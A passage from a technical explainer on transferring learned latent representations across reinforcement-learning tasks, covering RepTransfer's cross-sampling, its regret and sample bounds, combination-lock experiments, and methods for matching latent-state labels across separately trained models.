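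2. For each ordered pair of sources i and j, including pairs with i = j, the learner follows π_i in source i up to some step and notes the observation s̃ and the action ã. It sets source j's simulator to s̃, takes ã there and gets an observation s.
3. It picks an action a at random, sets source i's simulator to s, takes a and gets a next observation s'. It stores the triple (s,a,s').
4. It pools n triples from every pair. For each step of the episode it then fits one shared feature φ and one next-state factor μ_i per source by joint maximum likelihood.

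The learner then freezes φ and runs LSVI-UCB on it in the target.

The 2023 Conference on Learning Theory version of the paper is inconsistent about the third step. The sampling equation draws s' from task i, but the prose resets the simulator of "task k" without defining k. The proof starts in source k, draws s from source j and then measures the error of source k's model at s. This k, j, k order matches the equation's i, j, i, so "task k" in the prose must be the source where the sample began. Similarly, the printed likelihood sums over i and j but gives the next-state factor the index k, when it should have the index of the source that produced s'.

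Cross-sampling also requires each simulator to accept the other tasks' observations. In the navigation example, the simulator of a red building receives an image from a blue building and must place the agent at the same position on the map. It can do this only if it already links each image from the blue building to a position. The common labelling therefore comes from the simulators, and cross-sampling transfers it to the feature. Designers who can read the positions could train the decoder on them directly. Cross-sampling suits cases where they can restore a hidden state but cannot easily read it, such as a video game that can load the same saved state under different graphics.

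### Why the red and blue labels now agree

In the world with two latent states that never change, task 1 shows only red images and task 2 only blue ones. Cross-sampling from z1 produces these triples:

| Sources i and j | Starting image s̃ | Stored s | Stored s' | Factor that predicts s' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | R1 | R1 | R1 | μ₁ |
| 1 and 2 | R1 | B1 | R1 | μ₁ |
| 2 and 1 | B1 | R1 | B1 | μ₂ |
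| 2 and 2 | B1 | B1 | B1 | μ₂ |

Ordinary play gives only the triples with i = j. In the other triples, task 1 produces the same red images after B1 as after R1. The model must predict both outcomes through the same factor μ₁, so it predicts best when R1 and B1 have the same code.

Suppose the learner instead picks ψ₂, which gives R1 and B2 the code 1. In task 1, images from R1 follow R1 and images from R2 follow B2. If each state has two red images and the pairs contribute equally, ψ₂ lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.69 per triple, as much as grouping the red images wrongly does.

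Far fewer crossings would be enough. If only ten in 1,000 of the triples predicted by μ₁ began with a blue image, ψ₂ would still lower their total log-likelihood by about 56.

The earlier algebra for a target that mixes both colours now applies to every source. A feature that equals φ on red images and Πφ on blue ones fits the pooled data only if the latent states that Π exchanges behave identically in all the sources. Confusing these states does no harm in the target. The learner may still swap the names of z1 and z2 in both colours at once, which is also harmless.

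Cross-sampling also resolves the two-step example behind the impossibility theorem, in the version where every episode starts from the same image. From that starting image, task 2's simulator produces an image from B1. When task 1's simulator is set to the B1 image, it moves to R3 after a1. After a1, it also moves to R3 from R1, but to R4 from R2, so B1 must share a code with R1. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes online access.

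The first observation of an episode needs this extra step because no earlier transition produces it. The proof assumes that this observation has the same distribution in the sources and the target.

### From the source data to the target

The proof of RepTransfer's guarantee shows why the samples cross between tasks. Let err_k(s,a) be the total variation distance between the learned and the true prediction for source k. The proof combines the learned factors μ̂_k with the weights α_k(s') that relate the target to the sources:

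μ̃(s') = Σ α_k(s') μ̂_k(s'), summing over the sources k.

The learner does not know the weights and never computes μ̃, but the proof requires only that μ̃ exists. In the target, the error of the prediction φ̂(s,a)ᵀμ̃(s') is then at most the largest weight times the sum of the err_k. So each err_k must be small on average over the observations an agent encounters in the target.

Each of those observations, apart from the first, results from an earlier transition. In a Block MDP, the average error one step later depends only on the latent state and action. If the exploratory policy visits a latent state-action pair with probability λ, that pair contributes λ times its error to the overall average. The pair's error is therefore at most the overall average divided by λ, however often the target policy visits it. For general low-rank features, the smallest eigenvalue of the averaged matrix φφᵀ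 replaces λ.

The target's transitions are weighted sums of the sources' transitions, so err_k only needs to be small on observations that each source j produces. The triples that go from k to j and back measure err_k on exactly these observations. This is how reinforcement learning avoids the failure in the supervised example with discs.

A single reset would also work, with a small change to the argument that the paper doesn't make. The learner could play source j normally until it reaches s, then set source k's simulator to s and record the next observation. The exploratory policy in source j provides the coverage, and only the powers of K and of the largest weight in the bound change.

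#### The regret bound

The learned feature is never exact, so Agarwal and colleagues had to show that LSVI-UCB tolerates small errors. Earlier analysis required the error to be small at every observation and action, but theirs requires it only on average over the visits of each policy. If that average is ε, regret over T episodes grows as

dH²Tε + ᾱH²d^1.5 √T,

leaving aside logarithms. The first term adds the same loss in every episode, so an agent with a permanently wrong feature has no guarantee of approaching the best policy. RepTransfer collects enough source data to bring ε below 1/√T, after which the second term dominates. The regret is then

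Õ(ᾱH²d^1.5 √T),

where the tilde means that the expression omits logarithmic factors. Apart from ᾱ, this is the bound for an agent that knows the true feature from the start.

The number of generative samples per source is at most of the order of

A⁴ α_max³ d⁵ H⁷ K² T ψ⁻² × (log(|Φ|/δ) + K log|Υ|),

again up to logarithms. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ᾱ | The largest absolute weight of each source over all next observations, added up over the sources, at the step where this sum is largest |
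| α_max | The largest absolute weight of any single source |
| H, A | The number of steps in an episode and the number of actions |
| d | The dimension of the feature |
| T | The number of episodes that the agent will play in the target |
| K | The number of sources |
| ψ | A lower bound on reachability; with one-hot features, some policy in each source reaches every latent state and action with at least this probability |
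| Φ, Υ | The classes of candidate features and next-state factors |
| δ | The permitted probability that the guarantee fails |

The weights come from the task-relatedness assumption, μ_target(s') = Σ α_k(s')μ_k(s'). For a target that mixes red and blue equally, both weights are 1/2 and ᾱ is 1. Now suppose an image makes up 1% of what one source shows in some latent state and half of what the target shows in that state, and no other source shows it. Its weight is then 50. The regret bound is at least 50 times larger than with ᾱ = 1, and the agent needs 2,500 times as many target episodes for the same guarantee on average regret. The number of source samples required includes the factor α_max³, which is 125,000 here.

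The source sample complexity depends on T because a longer run in the target task requires a more accurate feature. The formula omits the samples needed to find exploratory policies, for which the appendix adds a term that grows as A⁹d¹⁶H²²ψ⁻⁴. For a combination lock with 25 steps, ten actions and 30 feature coordinates, ψ is at most 1/30, and this term is about 10⁶⁹ before constants and logarithms. The regret bound is also loose. In the same lock, with ᾱ = 1, it drops below the worst possible regret only after about 17 million episodes. The theorem establishes that the sample complexity is polynomial, but its numbers don't indicate how many samples a practical learner needs.

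### When ordinary play is enough

A learner doesn't need resets if every observation can occur in every source. Agarwal and colleagues require any policy in any source to reach each raw observation and action with probability at least ψ_raw times the smallest eigenvalue that measures the policy's coverage of the true feature. Any policy that explores the latent states well therefore also explores the raw observations well.

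The learner then skips cross-sampling. It records ordinary transitions from an exploratory policy in each source and fits the same joint likelihood. The labels agree because task 1 now shows blue images of its own, so μ₁ has to predict what follows R1 and what follows B1 without any help from another simulator. The regret bound is the same as before. Apart from the search for exploratory policies, the source cost grows as

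A³ α_max² d⁵ H⁷ K T ψ⁻² / ψ_raw,

with the same logarithms as before. The powers of A, α_max and K are lower than for cross-sampling, but the division by ψ_raw can outweigh this.

Agarwal and colleagues believe the condition is generally too strong to hold in practice. They expect the amount of source data needed to grow with the number of distinct observations, which would be prohibitive in most interesting problems. With three latent states, ten actions and a million images, for example, the least likely pair of image and action has a probability of at most one in ten million. If a policy visits all 30 pairs of latent state and action equally often, ψ_raw can be at most 0.000003, which multiplies the amount of source data needed by at least 330,000.

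Making only the labels agree takes much less overlap. If each source alone is enough to work out which images belong together, two labellings can be matched using one shared image for every latent state except one, which is identified by elimination. Ten latent states would need nine shared images, as long as each appears often enough to influence the fit. Sources can also be linked in a chain, with some images common to red and green and others common to green and blue.

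The proof requires more because it must also control the prediction error at every observation in the target. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not know whether full reachability is necessary.

### The combination-lock experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested both forms of access on combination locks with 25 steps. Each step has two good latent states and one bad one. In a good state, one of the ten actions leads to either good state at the next step with equal probability, and the other nine lead to the bad state, from which the agent cannot escape. The correct actions are chosen at random for each lock. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a good state. An agent's first move into the bad state earns 0.1 half the time, which misleads learners that chase early rewards. Opening a lock by random play would take on the order of 10²⁵ attempts.

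The first setting had five source locks, which produced observations in the same way but had different right actions. At each step, the target copied the right actions of a randomly chosen source. If the two good states had the same right action at that step, the experimenters drew again.

In the second setting, two sources had identical latent dynamics but no observations in common. The experimenters doubled the length of the observation vector and gave each source its own half, filling the other half with zeros. According to the appendix, each latent state in the target took its observations from one randomly chosen source.

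The table shows the mean number of target episodes an agent needed to solve the lock over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. An agent counted as having solved the lock when it reached a return of 1 in five consecutive rounds of 50 test runs.

| Feature used in the target | Shared observations | Disjoint observations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the best single source | Never solved | Never solved |
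| Learned from all sources, online access | 8,006 (295) | Never solved |
| Learned from all sources, generative access | 7,790 (268) | 7,764 (146) |
| True feature | 7,048 (165) | 7,336 (271) |
| None, learning from scratch | 181,450 (147,600) | 85,000 (14,470) |

"Never solved" means the agent failed within a fixed budget of samples. The agents that learned from scratch used BRIEE, the Block MDP algorithm of Zhang and colleagues.

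With shared observations, online and generative access worked about equally well. The gap of 216 episodes between them is within what five seeds would produce by chance. With disjoint observations, only cross-sampling worked, and it needed about 6% more episodes than with the true feature. Pre-training cut the number of target episodes by a factor of about 23 with shared observations and 11 with disjoint ones, but the factor of 23 is imprecise because the runs from scratch varied widely.

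These counts leave out the work done in the sources. The experimenters used BRIEE to train a policy in each source, and a source lock is presumably about as hard to learn as the target. Pre-training therefore saves effort overall only if episodes in the sources are easy to collect or the feature is used for several targets.

A shortage of data does not explain why online access failed. According to the appendix, both versions received the same number of samples, but its formulas give the online version more, 4,000 per step against 3,000 in the setting with two sources.

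The algorithm in the theorem maximises a likelihood, but the experimenters' code extended BRIEE's training objective to several sources, with a separate set of linear weights for each. In one of the two settings, they also simplified the sampling by resetting each simulator to one of the three latent states with equal probability, though a broken cross-reference leaves it unclear which setting. The experiment therefore tests whether crossed data helps, rather than the exact procedure behind the regret bound.

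### What the decoders learned

Agarwal and colleagues also plotted what each decoder did in the target. For every latent state and step, they drew 30 observations and averaged the decoder's three outputs. With a correct decoder, each of the three states activates a different output at a given step, though which state activates which output may change between steps. The plots show one seed, but they report similar behaviour in all five.

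In the setting with shared observations, the decoders from single sources merged states at a few steps:

| Source | Steps with merged states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 9, 17 |
| 2 | 1, 10 |
| 3 | 14, 15 |
| 4 | 7, 16, 24 |
| 5 | 13, 16 |

The number of mergers is consistent with their occurring where two latent states have identical transitions in a source. Each good state has its own randomly drawn right action, so the two good states at a given step share a right action with probability 1/10. Over five sources and 25 steps, the expected number of coincidences is 12.5, and the plots show 12 mergers. Training on all five sources removes the problem because the right actions coincide in every source at a given step with probability 1 in 100,000.

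With disjoint observations, the online decoder failed in a different way. It could number the states differently in the two sources, so different latent states activated the same output in the target. The decoder from cross-sampling numbered the states consistently. It merged states at some steps, but only where they had the same correct action, so the merging did not hurt the agent.

By a rough estimate that is not in the paper, mismatched labels would almost certainly stop the agent. At a given step, the target takes the two good states from different sources with probability 1/2. If the sources' labellings are random and independent, two such states share a code with probability 1/3, and their right actions differ with probability 9/10. Multiplying these gives a 0.15 chance of a harmful merger at each step, or an average of 3.75 harmful mergers over 25 steps. The chance of having none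 is only about 2%. At each harmful merger the agent picks the right action at most half the time, so four of them reduce its chance of opening the lock to at most 1/16.

Because the lock is synthetic, the experimenters knew the true latent state behind every observation and could tell merged states from mismatched labels, which would be much harder with camera images. But they also set the overlap between sources themselves, and tested only complete overlap and none. Natural tasks will often have partial overlap, and the results don't show how much a neural network would need to find a common labelling.

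Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the experiment verifies the need for generative access when sources share no observations. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because they tested one kind of online learner. Unlike the states in the symmetric example from the impossibility proof, the states of a combination lock can be told apart by their dynamics. If action 3 is right in one good state and action 7 in the other, a learner that knows both sources follow the same rules can match a red state to a blue one by its right action. The tested learner could not do this because it fitted separate weights for each source. An online learner that shared the latent dynamics across sources, or that kept six codes per step instead of three, might have succeeded.

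### Later work on source data

*The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, from October 2024, measures the difficulty of transfer by a coefficient α, which generalises the weights in the task-relatedness assumption. It proves that the amount of source data must grow at least as α² and gives an algorithm that achieves this rate for low-rank MDPs. Measured by the same coefficient, the source data required by RepTransfer's guarantee grows as α⁵ when it must also compensate for the factor ᾱ in the algorithm's regret. For α = 50, α² is 2,500 and α⁵ is about 310 million.

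Although its rate is better, the new algorithm needs a number of source samples proportional to the number of distinct observations, whereas RepTransfer's requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate features. With a million images and a well-chosen class of networks, RepTransfer's bound could be smaller. However, RepTransfer assumes an optimiser that can solve the joint likelihood problem, which may not be practical, while the new algorithm is computationally efficient.

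The new regret bound has dM in place of the d in RepTransfer's bound, where M is the number of sources. Tagging codes by source also multiplies the dimension by M. The 2024 paper still assumes generative access to the sources and cites the impossibility theorem as proof that this access is necessary, but the theorem covers only agents that see nothing but a frozen feature and the rewards.

Resets are impossible in many fields. Bose and colleagues mention precision medicine, where health records are plentiful but experiments are risky, and a patient can't be returned to an earlier condition. Their offline method, from February 2024, bases its uncertainty estimates on effective occupancy density, a measure of how well the sources together cover a point and its neighbourhood. Because coverage is combined, one source can make up for gaps in another. The error bound is inversely proportional to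 the square root of this density, so quadrupling the density halves the bound.

When the agent plans in the target, it penalises choices that rely on poorly covered points. In tests on a combination lock, methods without such a penalty earned less reward.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open which other kinds of access could get around their impossibility theorem. One candidate is the moment-matching method Mahajan and colleagues published in 2026. It needs no resets, but it works only if the latent states differ in their statistics.

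## Matching labels after training

One can match the labels of two trained decoders, without resets or retraining, if some evidence links their indices. The easiest evidence to use is a set of observations that both decoders can take as input. Without such a set, one can only compare the structure of the two learned models, which determines the match only if the states differ in that structure.

### Counting agreements

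Suppose runs A and B have each learned three latent states, and both decoders process the same 100 images. Counting how often index i from run A coincides with index j from run B gives a table:

| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| A: 2 | 1 | 18 | 16 |
| A: 3 | 27 | 2 | 1 |

If neither decoder made mistakes, each row and each column would have a single non-zero entry. Here the decoders disagree about some images, especially those that run A puts in state 2.

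A matching pairs each index of run A with a different index of run B. Its score is the number of images on which the runs agree under that matching. The best of the six matchings pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 1, and scores 30 + 16 + 27 = 73. The next best scores 48. Rows 1 and 2 both have their largest entry in column 2, so picking the largest entry in each row would give two of run A's states the same label.

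Finding the best one-to-one matching is an assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm, which Kuhn published in 1955, solves it without going through all the permutations:

1. Turn the counts into costs by subtracting each of them from the largest count, 30.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row from the whole row, then do the same for each column. Every matching uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so this changes the cost of all matchings by the same amount.
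3. Look for a matching that consists only of zeros. No cost is negative, so such a matching must be the best. If there is none, shift costs between rows and columns so that new zeros appear, and look again.

For the table above, the costs before and after step 2 are:

```
28   0  27         28   0  25
29  12  14    →    17   0   0
 3  28  29          0  25  24
```

On the right, the only matching that consists of zeros is the one that scores 73. No relabelling can remove the remaining 27 disagreements, so they measure how much the two runs differ beyond their labels. The algorithm's running time grows as n³ for n states, whereas the number of permutations grows as n!.

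Matching the labels requires only pairs of images that come from the same latent state, and the two images in a pair can differ. In the red and blue world where the latent state never changes, a red image followed by a blue one in the target task is such a pair. Applying run A's decoder to the red image and run B's to the blue one adds one more count to the table. An agent could therefore match the labels with a little target data, as long as it had kept both decoders.

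### How many shared observations are enough

If the decoders are perfect, one shared image from each state except one is enough to match all the labels. When images arrive at random from ten equally common states, the agent needs about 19 images on average to see nine of the states and about 29 to see all ten. For n equally common states, the average number grows as n log n.

Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved that the same rate holds when the decoders make mistakes. They study how to attach class names to clusters that a program has found in unlabelled data, using a few labelled examples. The indices of run A can play the part of the class names. One rule they analyse gives each cluster the name that most of its labelled examples have. If the n clusters are equally common, this majority vote finds the whole matching with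 probability at least 1 − δ, given at least

n log(n/δ) × (1 + 18/Δ²)

labelled examples. Here Δ is the gap between the share of the right name in a cluster and the share of the most common wrong name, taken for the cluster where the gap is smallest. Suppose there are ten clusters, the right name accounts for 80% of the examples in each, the most common wrong name accounts for 10%, and δ is 0.05. The formula then asks for about 2,000 examples.

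In practice, far fewer examples are enough. Dan and colleagues tested maximum likelihood, which scores each pairing of a name and a cluster by the log-probability of the examples, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. On images of the ten handwritten digits, with a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong, the method recovered the matching almost perfectly from fewer than 40 examples. Majority voting did worse, and needed about four times as many examples as maximum likelihood when two clusters overlapped heavily.

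Mistakes from individual examples do little harm because they soon average out. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes Castelli and Cover's result that, for two clusters whose distributions are known exactly, the error due to wrong labels falls exponentially with the number of labelled examples. Suppose each shared image independently points to the right matching with probability 0.9. The chance of choosing the wrong matching is then 10% with one image, 0.9% with a majority vote of five, and 0.03% with a majority vote of 11.

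### Keeping many runs consistent

Matching runs in pairs can produce contradictions. Suppose state 1 of run A matches state 2 of run B, which matches state 3 of run C, which matches state 2 of run A. Together, these matches imply that states 1 and 2 of run A are the same state.

Let P_ij be the permutation matrix that matches run j to run i. A set of matchings is cycle-consistent if P_il P_lj = P_ij for all runs i, l and j. According to *Sparse Quadratic Optimisation over the Stiefel Manifold with Application to Permutation Synchronisation* (2021), cycle consistency is equivalent to matching every run to one common list of labels, called the universe. Each run i then has a single permutation P_i, and P_ij = P_iP_jᵀ. For latent states, the universe is the list of true states in some fixed order.

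The simplest way to get consistency is to match every run to one reference run, but that run's mistakes then affect every matching. *Solving the multi-way matching problem by permutation synchronization* (Pachauri, Kondor and Singh, 2013) uses all the pairs at once. Take K runs with n states each, and arrange the matrices P_ij as blocks of one large matrix. If they are consistent, the large matrix equals UUᵀ, where U is the stack of P_1 to P_K. Since UᵀU is K times the identity, the large matrix has n eigenvalues equal to K, and all the others are zero. Its leading n eigenvectors therefore give U up to a rotation. When some pairwise matchings are wrong, the leading eigenvectors still combine the evidence from all pairs, and one can round the result to the nearest permutations. Pachauri and colleagues found this much more stable under noise than matching the sets one after another.

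*$C^2M^3$* (2024) shows the same problem with the hidden units of whole neural networks. When the experimenters applied a cycle of separately computed pairwise matchings to a network, they did not recover the original. Matching through a universe, a reference space shared by all the networks, recovered it exactly.

Geneticists often match clusters across many runs of programs such as Structure and Admixture, which describe each person's genome as a mixture of K ancestral clusters. The runs repeat the analysis from different random starts. *Clumppling* (Liu, Kopelman and Rosenberg, 2023) scores each pairing of two clusters by half the average squared difference between people's memberships in them. It finds the matching with the lowest total score for every pair of runs, then groups the runs that agree closely once matched.

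In *Clumppling 2.0*, Liu, Rosenberg and Ramachandran (2026) applied the updated program to the genomes of 399 people from Cape Verde, Africa and Europe. The 50 runs with five clusters fell into three groups, of 18, 18 and 14 runs. In one group the new fifth cluster consisted mainly of Cape Verdeans, in another it appeared among Iberian and French people, and in the last among French and British people. No relabelling turns one of these solutions into another, so averaging all 50 runs would mix different solutions even if the labels were matched perfectly.

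### Joining the frequency bands of speech

Audio engineers have a similar problem when they separate two voices recorded by two microphones. Echoes complicate the mixture. A Fourier transform of short stretches of the recording splits it into hundreds of narrow frequency bands. Within each band, the microphones record something close to a weighted sum of the voices, so independent component analysis can separate the voices one band at a time.

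The order of the two outputs is arbitrary in every band, so output 1 may be one speaker at 500 hertz and the other at 600. *Consistent ICA* (2020) points out that the permutation must be the same at every frequency to rebuild a voice. With 513 bands and two speakers, only one of the 2⁵¹² ways to line up the bands is right. Joining the bands without matching them would give two outputs that each contain parts of both voices, even though each band is correct on its own.

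The bands have no frequencies in common, but they cover the same stretch of time, so each moment works like a shared observation. All the frequencies of a voice tend to get louder when the speaker talks louder, so an engineer can match two bands by correlating their loudness over time. *A RobustICA Based Algorithm for Blind Separation of Convolutive Mixtures* (2014) lists this as the most common approach based on the properties of speech. It also notes that an error in one band makes errors in the following bands more likely. Comparing each band with a typical loudness pattern for each speaker avoids this buildup of errors, much as matching each run to a universe does when there are many runs.

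Other methods link the bands during separation. *Consistent Independent Low-Rank Matrix Analysis for Determined Blind Source Separation* (2020) describes two. Independent vector analysis (IVA) assumes that all the frequencies of a source occur together, and independent low-rank matrix analysis assumes that each source's spectrum over time follows a few recurring patterns.

Such assumptions reduce the problem but do not always remove it. *Subband Splitting* (2024) gives an example in which IVA assigned the low and high bands of an output to one speaker and the middle bands to the other. Vowels dominate the lower bands of speech and consonants appear in the higher ones, so distant bands do not always get louder together. When the experimenters used the true recordings to correct the permutations, IVA performed well at all frequencies, which showed that the fault lay in matching the bands rather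 than in separating the speakers within each band.

### Numbering states by a rule

An ordering rule assigns labels without comparing runs. Box, Jones and Whiteley (2018), in *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay*, use one for recordings from a rat's place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is at particular positions. Following a suggestion by Chopin, they number the hidden states in order of first appearance, so the state at the start of the recording is 1 and the next new state is 2.

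They build the rule into the model by pairing the current state with the number of different states visited so far. This raises the number of possible values from n to n(n+1)/2, which is 55 when n is 10. Permuting the parameters now changes the likelihood, so the n! equivalent labellings of a single recording reduce to one.

Numbering states by first appearance can give the same state different labels in different recordings, because the states may appear in a different order. If the order in one recording is z1, z3, z2, these states get the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If the order in another is z3, z2, z1, then z3 is 1, z2 is 2 and z1 is 3, so every state has a different number in the two recordings. The rule matches labels across recordings only if the states first appear in the same order in all of them.

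Ordering states by frequency has a similar weakness, even when the true frequencies are the same in every data set. Suppose two states account for 35% and 33% of visits. In a sample of 1,000 independent visits, the rarer state has the higher count about 22% of the time. The order therefore differs between two such samples about a third of the time.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

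A shared set of inputs, called anchors, can also replace the run's own coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced this method. Choose anchors a₁ to a_m and describe each input s by

r(s) = ( sim(φ(s), φ(a₁)), …, sim(φ(s), φ(a_m)) ),

where sim is the cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by their lengths. Relabellings and rotations preserve inner products and lengths, so if two runs differ only in this way, r(s) is the same in both.

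With one-hot codes, the order of the anchors becomes the common labelling. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ come from z1, z2 and z3, every image from z2 gets the vector (0, 1, 0) in every run. One state needs no anchor, since its images are the only ones with the vector (0, 0, 0). If two states have no anchor, they share this vector and the method merges them.

When the two runs use different observations, the anchors must come in pairs that show the same thing. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) applied the method to reinforcement learning, using a car-racing game whose grass can be green, red or blue. When they knew exactly how the colours differed, they made the pairs by recolouring images. Otherwise, they played the same sequence of actions in both versions of the game, starting from the same random seed.

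Replay requires only online access to each task, not resets to chosen states. But the environment must be deterministic and start from the same hidden state in both tasks. In the example behind the impossibility theorem, the agent cannot choose whether an episode starts in z1 or z2, so replaying its actions would not produce reliable pairs.

In R3L, each agent's controller receives relative vectors during training as well. The encoder changes throughout training, which moves the anchors. To slow this movement, R3L averages the new anchor vectors with the old ones. The printed formula gives the new vectors a weight of 0.999, which would hardly slow the movement, so the two weights are probably swapped.

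Ricciardi and colleagues later compared relative vectors with a map fitted directly from one run's features to another's. Four versions of the images and four driving tasks make 16 combinations, and an agent for any of them can reuse an existing encoder and controller. The table gives average scores for an encoder trained on green grass:

| Controller trained for | No alignment | Relative vectors | Fitted map |
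|---|---|---|---|
| Blue grass, standard task | −4 | 794 | 829 |
| Green grass, slow car | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Green grass, different order of commands | 106 | 781 | 846 |

The fitted map has the advantage of working with agents already trained in the ordinary way. But neither method works for every task. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the experimenters could not train agents on relative vectors at all. The fitted map scored better than no alignment but much lower than agents trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight mismatch between features is enough to cause a crash.

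Collecting pairs can be the hard part. *ReLATE* (2026) mentions a method that starts from a few known pairs and uses them to estimate more.

### Matching states by their transitions

If nothing links the observations, a learner can still compare the latent models. Let T_A and T_B be the transition matrices from the two runs. If the runs found the same states, then T_B = ΠT_AΠᵀ for some permutation matrix Π, and the learner can search for a Π that satisfies this equation, though there may be more than one.

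Take three states that always follow each other in a cycle, from z1 to z2 to z3 and back to z1:

```
     0  1  0
T =  0  0  1
     1  0  0
```

Moving every label one or two places along the cycle leaves T unchanged. Swapping two labels reverses the direction of the cycle, which changes T. So three of the six labellings fit equally well. If the learner picks one of these three at random, it is right a third of the time and otherwise mislabels all three states.

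If z1 instead stays where it is with probability 0.1 and moves on with probability 0.9, it is the only state with a non-zero entry on the diagonal of the transition matrix. That entry identifies z1 in both runs, and the direction of the cycle identifies the other two states, so only one labelling remains. If all three states had the same chance of staying where they are, the labelling would still be ambiguous.

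The symmetries of the latent model are the relabellings that leave T unchanged. When there are actions, a symmetry must leave the transition matrix of every action unchanged, as in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, give the general statement. They consider two N × N tables D¹ and D² that describe how N items relate to each other in two systems. A matching π has the error

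L(π) = Σ (D¹_ij − D²_π(i)π(j))², summing over all i and j.

If σ is a symmetry of D¹, then applying σ before π gives a matching with exactly the same error. To prove it, write out

L(πσ) = Σ (D¹_ij − D²_πσ(i)πσ(j))²

and substitute k = σ(i) and l = σ(j). As i and j run through all the items, so do k and l, and the sum becomes

L(πσ) = Σ (D¹_σ⁻¹(k)σ⁻¹(l) − D²_π(k)π(l))².

Undoing a symmetry is also a symmetry, so the first entry in the bracket equals D¹_kl. The sum is then L(π).

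Xu and Kanan apply the theorem to tables of dissimilarities, but the proof does not require D to be symmetric across the diagonal, so it also covers transition matrices. With several actions, one sums the errors over all actions. Neither more data nor a better search can distinguish matchings that differ by a symmetry, though sampling noise may make one look slightly better by chance.

### An experiment with colours

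Xu and Kanan's application comes from research on perception. To study whether two people experience colours the same way, researchers ask each person how similar pairs of colours look and match the two tables of answers without using the colours' names. One published study used nine fully saturated hues, equally spaced around the colour circle. In a standard geometric model of colour, turning the circle by one place leaves all the distances between hues unchanged. The set has 18 symmetries, nine rotations and nine reflections.

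Xu and Kanan look for such problems by measuring a "catastrophic cost". They consider only relabellings that move at least half the colours, each by more than a quarter of the set's diameter, and take the smallest change that any of these makes to the table of distances. The nine equally spaced hues score 0 and a published set of 93 colours scores 0.33. Taking the smallest change over all relabellings gives misleading results for large sets. By that measure the 93 colours score 0.0025, worse than the nine-colour set's 0.0794 in a different colour geometry, only because they include near-duplicates that can swap places with almost no effect on the distances.

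On simulated data arranged in an exact ring, giving the search 64 times as many restarts reduced the average displacement only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, the search found the right matching however many restarts it was given. Adding hues around the same circle did not help either, and the cost function stayed at zero from six hues to 72.

Xu and Kanan then replaced the nine colours with another set of nine and kept everything else fixed. They chose the new set for its high catastrophic cost in the geometric models of colour, without looking at the networks. They took 93 internal representations from 12 computer-vision models, split the units of each into two halves, and matched the colours between the halves. The correct matching was known, since each colour should match itself.

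| | Nine equally spaced hues | Nine chosen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour matched correctly | 8.6% | 52.7% |
| Average displacement | 0.415 | 0.034 |
| Catastrophic mismatches | 75.3% | 2.2% |

None of the 93 representations had an exact symmetry, even for the equally spaced hues, but an approximate symmetry was enough to spoil most of the matchings. Nine colours drawn at random still led to catastrophic mismatches in 15.1% of cases, so avoiding a regular pattern does not always prevent them. In a similar test with striped patterns at different angles, making the spacing slightly unequal did not help, but making it clearly unequal cut catastrophic mismatches from 51.6% to 19.4%.

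The symmetry depends on both the set and its geometry. People's judgements of the nine hues are uneven enough that the original design worked for them. The corresponding remedy for latent states would be to choose source tasks in which the states behave differently from one another. Xu and Kanan have not tested their approach on matching features between training runs.

### When unpaired alignment has one answer

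Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove a similar result for continuous latent variables. They ask when two models of the same data determine the map that takes each data point's representation in one model to its representation in the other. They assume the following:

- The data lie near a smooth, connected surface of bounded extent, with fewer dimensions than the observations.
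- The data cover the whole surface with a smooth, positive density.
- Any noise is small enough that each observation has a single nearest point on the surface, which is the point it came from.
- Each model gives every point on the surface its own representation, and both this map and its inverse are smooth.

Ordinary distances between representations are unsuitable for matching, because a model can stretch its latent space without fitting the data any worse. Syrota and colleagues instead measure distance along the data surface. They use the decoder, which turns a representation back into an observation, to measure how far the output moves as the representation changes. Two separately trained models then give the same distance between any two data points.

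The functions f_a and f_b turn the representations of models a and b into data points, so the right alignment from a to b is A = f_b⁻¹f_a. Suppose a map T, like A, preserves all the distances and the distribution of the representations. Then f_bTf_a⁻¹, which goes from the data to model a, through T to model b, and back to the data, preserves distances and density, so it is a symmetry of the data. If the only symmetry is the identity, which leaves every point in place, T must equal A. Any other symmetry S gives a wrong alignment, f_b⁻¹Sf_a, that fits just as well. The alignment is therefore identifiable exactly when the data have no symmetry other than the identity.

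They also prove that having no symmetry is generic, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the density can remove all symmetries, and once they are gone, no sufficiently small change can bring one back. On a sphere with uniform density, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. A small bump in the density leaves only those that keep the bump in place. A smaller bump elsewhere leaves a single reflection, and a third bump off the mirror plane removes that too.

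The condition matters when the two models receive independent samples. If they represent the same finite set of observations in an unknown order, the matching is almost surely unique even on the uniform sphere, because the distances between randomly drawn points are all different.

#### The method and its results

Syrota and colleagues' method, Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment, first matches points whose distances to all the other points have similar distributions. This is a linear problem with no false optima. In four stages, the method then shifts the weight to the harder criterion of preserving every pairwise distance. Finally, it trains two neural networks, one for the alignment and one for its inverse, and refines them on pairs of points that are each other's nearest match.

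The tests used image models trained with two different assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables. The two samples to be aligned shared no images. The table gives the share of test images for which the same image's representation in the other model ranked first among all the candidates. There were 10,000 candidates for each of the first two data sets and 19,962 for the faces.

| Images | The new method | Best other method without pairs | Best method with class labels | Network fitted to true pairs |
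|---|---|---|---|---|
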